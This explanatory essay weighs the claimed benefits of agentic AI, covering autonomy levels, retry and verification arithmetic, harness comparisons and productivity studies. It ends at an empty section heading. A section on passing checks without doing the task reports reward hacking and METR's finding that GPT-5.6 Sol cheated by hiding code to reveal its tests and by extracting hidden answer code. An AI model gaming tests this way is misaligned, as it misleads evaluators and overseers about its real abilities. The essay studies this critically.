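# Agenticness as a helpful property and as an impact multiplier: the benefits of AI systems that work with limited supervision

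## What agenticness means and the two claims made for it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, a language model can explain how to bake a cake but cannot buy the ingredients. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and adding software that calls it repeatedly.

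The software sends the model the user's goal along with a description of each tool. The model replies with text that names a tool and supplies the input for it, say a search for cocoa powder at a nearby grocer. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again, so that its next reply takes the result into account. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer or a question for the user, or when someone interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, cites the software developer Simon Willison's short definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

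People disagree about how much a system must do alone to count as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's study counts any AI system with tools that let it act. So an AI system that waits for a person's approval before every click is an agent by Anthropic's definition, but arguably not by OpenAI's.

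*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023 by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, treats agenticness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. It also makes two separate claims about why more agenticness might be good.

### The definition and its four components

Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as the degree to which a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments ...". They break it into four components.

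Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a person to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has higher goal complexity than a classifier that can only sort those questions by subject. Environmental complexity is how complex the settings are in which the system can succeed, including how many fields, parties and tools they involve and how long the system must operate. A program that plays every board game expertly has higher environmental complexity than one that plays only chess.

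Adaptability is the capacity to cope with the unexpected. For example, a human customer service representative can deal with a request nobody has made before, while an automated system that follows fixed rules cannot. Independent execution is the extent to which the system reliably reaches its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than one that always needs a driver's hands on the wheel.

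Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from capability, meaning how well a system performs a given task or how general its abilities are. A chess engine can beat every human and still have little agenticness, because it does one thing in one environment. But the two concepts overlap more than the paper suggests. Agenticness includes goal complexity, which depends partly on the range of goals a system can reach, and independent execution, which depends partly on how reliably it succeeds. If a system counts as more agentic partly because it succeeds more often, then some of the case for agenticness is true by definition. The claim that acting with less supervision brings benefits of its own needs evidence.

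The definition also does not require consciousness, moral patienthood (having interests that matter morally), a human-like manner or a body, though the word "agent" tends to suggest them. Many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots. Nor does agenticness mean that a system sets its own goals. Shavit and colleagues assume throughout that people define the goals and determine the environment. Similarly, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, uses "autonomy" only for automation without a human in the loop, not for independent volition.

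Three human parties shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the underlying model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, which includes writing its standing instructions and choosing its tools. The user starts a session and gives the agent its goal. For a scheduling assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI is the model developer, the company that makes the app is a system deployer, and the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. One organisation can hold several roles. OpenAI is also a deployer here because it runs the infrastructure that connects the model to its tools.

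The division matters when something goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to let the agent make purchases. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Because each of them can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

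### The two claims

The first claim, "agenticness as a helpful property", is that a more agentic version of a particular system may in many cases do more good than the less agentic version. The claim includes four ways this could happen.

One benefit is better output. A model that can search the web and revise its queries based on what it finds may answer questions about events that happened after its training ended. Another is saving the user time. Someone who describes the code they want may prefer a system that writes the code, runs it, assesses the results and makes corrections without handing back each step. The third is a better way to learn the user's preferences, as when an assistant asks a well-timed question in plain language instead of making the user work through an app full of settings. This fits a little awkwardly with the other benefits because a system that stops to ask relies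 more on the user, but it is still agentic in judging when a question is worth the interruption.

The last benefit is scale, meaning that one user may get far more done or one system may serve many more people. Shavit and colleagues use the example of radiology. A tool that only classifies images makes a radiologist slightly faster, but one that also compiled reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions without supervision could free enough time for the radiologist to see many more patients. They give an example like this for each benefit, but no measurements.

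The second claim, "agenticness as an impact multiplier", concerns AI as a whole. The argument is that many of the large effects people expect from AI depend on its spreading widely through society, which may require agenticness. Agenticness may be required by definition, because people often include autonomy in their idea of advanced AI. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Agenticness may also be required in practice, if the economic gains depend on systems that can act alone. To the extent that either is true, the effects of AI in general should become more frequent and more pronounced, and arrive sooner, as agenticness rises.

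Shavit and colleagues think AI probably already counts as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, even without further advances in agenticness. Agenticness therefore multiplies effects that would partly exist anyway, and it can multiply harms as well as benefits. They note that earlier general-purpose technologies raised living standards over time but also did significant harm to many people who lived through their introduction.

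Either claim could be true without the other. A more agentic assistant could serve its users better while AI's effect on the economy stayed modest. Unattended agents could also spread quickly and change a great deal, even if each did slightly worse work than a supervised one.

Both claims have conditions. The helpful-property claim assumes that developers design the system safely and that everyone involved follows suitable practices for safety and accountability. The benefits must also exceed the cost of setting up the agent and operating it safely. Shavit and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the benefits of agentic systems clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse.

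### Five levels of autonomy

Of the four components, independent execution is the easiest for a developer to limit deliberately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases a scale on it, sorting agents by the role that remains for the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The user can be another AI agent, though the cases below involve people. The paper's example systems reflect public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

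| Level | User's role | Control the user must have | Example systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Planning, and a say before any action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Ability to take over the work and hand it back; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
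| 4 | Approver | Approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft; The AI Scientist, which automates research |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a research report on the economic impact of generative AI. The scale works just as well for the smaller task that opens Shavit and colleagues' paper, in which a user wants help baking a good chocolate cake tonight.

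At level 1 the user runs the errand, picking the recipe, writing the shopping list and opening the grocer's website. The agent summarises a recipe on request or suggests a search for a particular kind of cocoa, and it buys nothing without the user's approval.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user might choose the recipe and leave the shopping to the agent. The agent fills a basket that both can see and reports that the shop has run out of dark chocolate. The user can take over the basket at any time and put in something else.

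A level 3 agent leads by proposing the recipe, the shop and the list, and it asks questions that only the user can answer, such as whether any guest has a nut allergy. The user may no longer be able to edit the basket directly. If they dislike the choice of butter, they ask the agent by message to change it.

At level 4, the user says beforehand which actions need approval, such as any payment. The agent then chooses the recipe, shop and brands itself, and asks the user only for the password to the grocer's account and approval of the total. A level 3 agent would ask what sort of cake the user has in mind instead of presenting a finished choice to confirm.

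At level 5 the user makes the request and the ingredients arrive at the door. In between, the user can only read a log of what the agent is doing or shut it off. In the example of the plane ticket to Japan, a level 4 agent with a rule about payments would have asked the user to approve the fare before paying, which helps if the user reads what they approve. At level 5, only a user who happened to be watching the log could have stopped the purchase. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified where the agent works in a closed environment with no effect on the outside world, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

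### Autonomy as a choice

In their example, Feng and colleagues change only the user's role and keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. From this they argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends largely on the tools an agent has. A program that only does calculations, unsupervised in the background, has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

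Some companies already make the choice explicitly. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out the whole job from a single request, but the company has a person approve consequential actions because an unchecked repair can corrupt downstream data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out multi-step tasks, but ExxonMobil lets it only advise, partly because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is in the well.

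Autonomy is independent of capability only within limits, and Feng and colleagues' own proposed test of autonomy shows one of them. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator adds user involvement one level at a time until it passes. A weak agent therefore cannot earn level 5 on hard tasks, whatever level its designer intended. Zheng and colleagues adopt what is probably a more defensible version of the argument, in which capability sets a ceiling on autonomy and people choose a level at or below it.

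*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) raises a different objection, about agency. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people get to correct it, so reliable work requires tighter limits on what it can affect. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run more or less unattended because it changes no official record, but one that submits legal filings needs more supervision. On this view, developers can still choose an agent's level of autonomy, but giving it more autonomy narrows what it can safely be allowed to do.

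It is also unclear whether the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to the agents in their index and found that most operate across a range. An ordinary chat may be at level 1 while the "deep research" function of the same product runs at levels 3 to 5. Agents built with HubSpot's business software operate at levels 1 to 3 while an employee is configuring them, and at level 5 once a change in a database can trigger them. Anthropic goes further and treats autonomy as a feature of each deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user chooses to supervise. In its coding agent, Claude Code, the longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly across several model releases. If capability alone explained the growth, there should have been a jump with each new model. This is indirect evidence from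 one company's product, but it fits the idea that people often grant less autonomy than a model could handle, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang".

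## Better results: how acting, checking and revising raise quality

Shavit and colleagues list better output first among the benefits of agenticness, and give the example of a model that browses the web and rewrites its own queries. Suppose a user asks such a model whether a museum will be open on a public holiday next month. The model's training ended a year ago, so its information about the museum's hours may be out of date.

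The agent searches for the museum and the holiday, and the top result is a notice with last year's hours. It sees that the notice is old, adds the current year to the query and searches again. It finds this year's calendar, which lists the museum as open, and a news article about building work. It then searches for the building work and finds an announcement that the museum has closed until spring. The agent tells the user that the museum will be shut.

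With the same web access, a system that searched once and summarised the top result would have given the wrong answer. The improvement came from using each result to decide what to search for next. This only works if the agent recognises when a result is inadequate, and the old notice contained no sign that it was.

Programming often gives clearer feedback. When an agent runs code that crashes, it gets an error message that usually points to the faulty line. It can also run tests, which are small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. The agent then edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass. How much this improves the result depends on how likely each try is to succeed and how good the check is.

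### Retries and imperfect checks

The arithmetic is simplest when the agent can tell for certain whether an answer is right. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that gets a task right 60% of the time reaches 94% with three tries, and one that gets it right only 10% of the time reaches 90% with 22 tries.

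In practice, repeated tries are rarely independent. A model that misreads a question once will often misread it the same way again. In the extreme case, a model that averages 60% per try always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, so retrying adds nothing. Revising can do better than repeating because an error message or a search result gives the next try information that the last one lacked.

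Checks are sometimes wrong too. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also accepts 20% of wrong ones. If p is 60%, each try has a 60% chance of producing a correct answer and an 8% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. The agent stops at the first answer that passes. Even with unlimited tries, that answer is right with probability 0.6/0.68, or about 88%. Three tries already give the agent an 85% chance of a correct answer, so more tries add little.

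A check that accepts some wrong answers limits accuracy more on hard tasks. If only 10% of tries are correct, the same check limits the agent to 36% accuracy, because the agent produces so many wrong answers that the check could accept. Rejecting correct answers also lowers the limit. If the check in the 60% example rejected half of the correct answers, the limit would fall from 88% to 79%.

Faulty checks are common even in tests that researchers use to compare models. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that one leading model did not consistently solve.

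A strict check can make an unreliable generator useful. Bhati also describes a system at Meta that uses a language model to write tests for existing software and filters out the ones that don't help. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% exercised code that the existing tests had missed. In wider use at Meta, engineers accepted 73% of the tests the system recommended. They would presumably have found it much less useful if they'd had to filter the tests themselves.

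### Errors over a long task

Retries help with a single answer, but many tasks need a long series of correct steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error ruins the result, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time.

Revision makes an agent much more likely to complete a long task. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Some errors can't be repaired, though. The agent can easily rewrite a bad search query, but it can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable plane ticket.

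Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, apply the same kind of multiplication to office work, using records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, from the first request to the final payment. Half of the purchases had five or fewer recorded events, and 99% had no more than 24. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would get through 24 steps without error 79% of the time. It would almost never get through the 990 events of the longest purchase without error.

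In their formula, the agent can also hand steps to a person, and every step the person handles counts as correct. If the 99% agent hands over 20 of its 100 steps at random, its chance of finishing without error rises only from 37% to 45%, far less than it gains from repairing most of its own mistakes. Handing over the riskiest steps should work better. Under Pal and Bhattacharya's rule, the agent therefore hands over a step if the records contain few similar cases, if they don't clearly favour one next action, or if a lot of money is at stake.

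These figures assume that errors at different steps are unrelated. Pal and Bhattacharya point out that the product is too low when correct steps tend to occur together, for instance because a case returns several times to a situation the agent handles well. The calculation is more useful for showing why small differences in reliability matter than for predicting how well a particular agent will do.

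### The same model in different software

Researchers can find out what the loop contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, called the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, suits this kind of test. Its simple puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

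OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two harnesses for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of deleting parts of it. With these two changes, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

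OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that the harness caused a poor score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own September 2026 test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on games that are not fully public. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories.

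| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter harness than at its highest with the Standard harness. On games it solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter.

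This is good evidence that an agent learns more from its actions when it can remember why it took them. Under both harnesses, Astra played without a person's help and could act and revise, so the comparison isn't evidence that autonomy or the ability to act and revise improves results.

Better models also account for a lot of the improvement. On ARC Prize's minimal harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The effects of model and harness are hard to separate completely, because OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and a harness that discards that reasoning puts them in a situation they were not trained for. ARC Prize still has a reason to keep the minimal harness, because it gives models from different companies the same conditions.

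Chen and colleagues (2026), whose work Bhati summarises, studied checking more directly in an experiment with coding agents on SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes. The agents wrote tests about as often on problems they failed as on problems they solved. Many of the tests displayed what the code did but did little to check whether it was correct. Prompting the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the results.

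This fits the arithmetic above, in which the quality of a check limits what extra tries can achieve. An agent that misunderstands a request can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its faulty code will pass. But the experiment varied only the amount of testing, so it does not show how the agents would have done with no feedback from running their code.

### Whether less supervision improves the result

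The person can stay involved while the agent acts and revises. The user asking about the museum could approve each search, or read the first result and suggest adding the year, and the answer would be at least as good.

Some evidence suggests that human involvement improves an agent's work. Bhati describes a 2025 study by Microsoft Research in which 19 developers used an interactive agent on 33 real programming problems. They resolved about half, and developers who worked with the agent in increments did better than those who handed over the whole problem at once. The study was small and observational, so the way of working may not have caused the difference. Still, if removing the person improved quality by itself, one would expect the opposite result.

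Autonomy can improve quality indirectly by making more attempts practical. Few people would approve 22 separate attempts to reach the 90% in the earlier example, or follow an agent through 100 steps to catch its mistakes, because the time this takes can easily outweigh the benefit. An unattended agent can keep going for as long as the results justify the computing cost. The drawback is that the person who knows what they wanted is no longer checking the work along the way.

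### Passing the check without doing the task

The loop fails most seriously when the agent satisfies the check without achieving the goal, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass a set of tests might find out which answers the tests expect and write code that returns only those answers, instead of fixing the program.

The more times an agent tries, the more likely it is that a failed attempt will pass the check. If an agent cannot do a task at all and the check wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, the agent has a 63% chance of producing something that passes in 100 independent tries. The risk is greater if the agent looks for weaknesses in the check, because its chance of passing on each try then rises as it learns. Bhati reports that researchers found reward hacking in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon, a 2026 benchmark of very long programming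 tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered the problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

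METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long human experts need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. One way to write the curve is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

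METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would later face. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

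The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. If METR counts them as failures, which is its usual rule, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

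METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly, while counting it as success credits work the model never did. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

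Time horizon estimates are uncertain even without cheating, especially for the strongest models, because METR has too few hard tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

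The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that errors as large as the usual differences between people could more than double or halve a model's horizon, but estimates of how fast horizons are growing changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A tenfold increase in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

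METR's tasks also suit agents that act, check and revise. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that METR itself acknowledges that a computer can score all the tasks and that very few penalise mistakes. An agent can try something, see it fail and try again, which is often impossible in ordinary work. Long time horizons on these tasks therefore don't show that people can leave agents alone with equally long jobs elsewhere. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported a 35% success rate for its agents working without help on internal research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

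*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update includes longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks whose results a computer could check. But when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. An agent can revise such a design repeatedly, but it gets no error message to show whether the new version is better.

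## The user's time: instructing, answering questions and checking

If a computer can't tell whether an agent's work is any good, a person has to check it. That takes time, which counts against another benefit on Shavit and colleagues' list, saving time for the user. A user who hands an agent a programming job no longer has to write the code, but they still have to explain the job, answer the agent's questions, check the result and repair it if it is wrong. As an equation:

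*time saved = time by hand − (instructing + answering questions + checking + chance of failure × repair time)*

Suppose a user wants a script that combines a year of sales spreadsheets, and writing it by hand would take 120 minutes. They spend 10 minutes writing the request and 5 answering the agent's questions. Checking takes 20 minutes because they can compare the script's totals with the company's accounts. There is a 20% chance that the script is wrong and needs 90 minutes of repair, which adds 18 minutes on average. The agent therefore saves the user an average of 120 − (10 + 5 + 20 + 18) = 67 minutes.

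Now suppose the job is a change to an old, complicated program, which would also take 120 minutes by hand. The user has no totals to compare, so they have to read the new code and work out what it does, which takes 50 minutes. The agent gets this kind of job wrong 70% of the time, and repair again takes 90 minutes, which averages 63 minutes across all jobs. The result is 120 − (10 + 5 + 50 + 63) = −8, so the user loses 8 minutes on average.

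This user could have saved time by supervising the agent more closely as it worked. Suppose approving its steps took 30 minutes but left only 20 minutes of checking at the end, and the user's corrections cut the chance of failure to 30%. Checking would still take 50 minutes in total, but expected repair time would fall from 63 minutes to 27, so the user would save 28 minutes instead of losing 8. Leaving the agent alone only moved the checking to the end, when mistakes were harder to fix. With the spreadsheets, however, approving each step would add work and prevent few failures.

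The equation doesn't include the agent's working time. If the user does something else in the meantime, an agent that works for three hours takes no more of their attention than one that works for three minutes. This is the attraction of an asynchronous agent, which works alone until it returns a result. A synchronous agent works alongside a person who follows and steers it, so the time that person spends waiting and watching counts too.

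### One check for several steps

Unattended work saves the most time when one check at the end can replace many along the way. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this. A job is a fixed sequence of steps, and a firm decides which steps to give to a person and which to AI. When AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, each step's output goes into the next, and a worker checks only the last output. If the worker finds that it is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain until it gets it right.

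If the steps succeed independently with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, and the worker needs time t to prompt and check one attempt, the worker's expected time is t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ). A chain that works one time in four takes four attempts on average, and the worker has to check each one.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. They state no unit of time, but minutes will do.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
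|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered separately, steps 1 and 2 are quicker by hand. Step 2 takes 6 minutes by hand but would take 3.5/0.3, or about 12 minutes, with AI. The whole job takes 35.4 minutes if AI does only step 3, but 15.6 minutes if AI does all three steps as a chain. The chain succeeds just 26% of the time, so the worker checks it about four times, but each check takes only 4 minutes. Letting AI do step 2 saves time even though AI does it badly, because stopping for a person there would break the chain.

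The saving depends on the assumption that checking the whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that longer chains might take longer to check, but they argue that chaining still helps as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately. But in the example, the three-step chain would take longer than the original arrangement if steps 1 and 2 each added more than about two and a half minutes to every check. If the worker had to check all three steps as carefully as they would separately, the chain would take 127 minutes.

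One check of the final output is enough only if early mistakes show up in it. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who has AI run an analysis and then write the report, and they assume that checking the report takes the same effort as it would if AI had done only the writing. That seems optimistic, because if the analysis left out half the customers, the report could still read well, and the data scientist would find the omission only by going back to the data.

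The order of the steps matters too. Another of their examples has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile and the firm does everything by hand, in 28 minutes. If the two good steps come first, AI can do both with a single check, and the job takes about 24 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on how people use Claude at work. They found that AI does consecutive steps of a job far more often than chance would predict, and that it is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones. For the occupational data, they had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, but they got similar results with business processes that practitioners had put in order. These findings fit the theory, but they don't measure how much time the chains saved.

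### Why workers stop checking

In the chaining model, somebody always checks the final result. Real workers can skip the check, and doing so may be rational. In the spreadsheet example, checking and expected repair together take 38 minutes. If the user skips both, they have a 20% chance of missing an error. They save time on average unless a missed error later takes up more than 190 minutes of their time. If it takes up someone else's time instead, the user has even less reason to check.

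Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice. A worker decides how often to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend on checking what comes back. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The chance that a task handed to AI ends in success is therefore

*AI's success rate + (1 − AI's success rate) × chance of catching an error × worker's success rate*

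The worker weighs success and failure against their own effort. In the paper's main numerical example, success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time while the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who is very bad at checking therefore loses an average of 1.4 points (10% of 14) by delegating a task, but saves the effort of doing it. They do every task by hand if that effort is worth 1.3 points to them, but if it is worth 1.5 points, they delegate every task without checking, and their success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

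Huang and colleagues show that a worker ends up doing every task by hand, delegating every task without checking, or delegating every task and checking the results. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks they delegate, so the best share is always all or none. As a result, a tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one of these approaches to another.

Getting better at checking can make the results worse. Suppose doing a task by hand takes a worker effort worth 1 point. While they are bad at checking, they do everything themselves and succeed 75% of the time. With the same numbers as before, they switch to delegating once a worthwhile check would catch about 35% of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls slightly, to 74%. The effort they save makes up for this for the worker, but their employer cares more about success and is worse off. The employer gains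 only if the worker gets even better at checking.

Better AI can backfire in the same way. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, delegating without checking loses only 0.7 points. A worker who can't check well, and for whom saving the effort is worth 1 point, now delegates everything, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

The switches are sudden partly because the model is simple. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster the more the worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes smoother. Some workers still delegate too much from the employer's point of view.

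Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses in 38 patient cases to show how real data could fit the model. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The AI did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15, taking about a third less time per case than alone. According to the model, the clinician spent more than 90% of the time with AI on checking but caught only 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues don't present this as a test of the model, and a difference of two cases could easily be chance. But the example shows how a measured time saving can hide a loss of quality.

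### METR's trial with experienced developers

The user in these models knows how long checking takes and how often the AI fails, but real users may not. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

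When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor Pro is a code editor whose built-in agent can search and edit files, run commands and correct its own errors. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes after another developer reviewed the work.

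Fixing the tasks in advance was important because some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed contributions, and AI can raise both without making anyone more productive. For instance, it can write longer code that does the same thing.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, completion times were 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

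METR's researchers also reviewed a sample of the screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and solving it himself. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

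This looks a lot like the second worked example above, where a high failure rate and slow checking use up the time the agent saves. But reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took only about 9% of the developers' time, too little to explain the slowdown by itself.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. The AI was unreliable, the projects were large and complex, and the developers relied on unwritten knowledge about them. The developers also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and it seemed to slow them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Their optimism about AI probably led them to use it when it didn't help. Becker and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to put much weight on any single explanation.

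The developers may have cared about more than time. After the study, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. A developer might reasonably accept slightly slower work that is less tiring, though to make that choice they'd have to know that it was slower.

The result applies to a narrow group. Becker and colleagues think AI could speed up people who are starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, developers who used AI to build a simple web server finished 56% faster. The trial also compared working with AI to working without it, so it did not measure the effect of supervising AI less. Becker and colleagues mention early tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on several of the same projects. The model often got the main part of a task right but typically left out documentation or important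 tests, so a developer would still have had to finish the job.

### Why the newer data are hard to interpret

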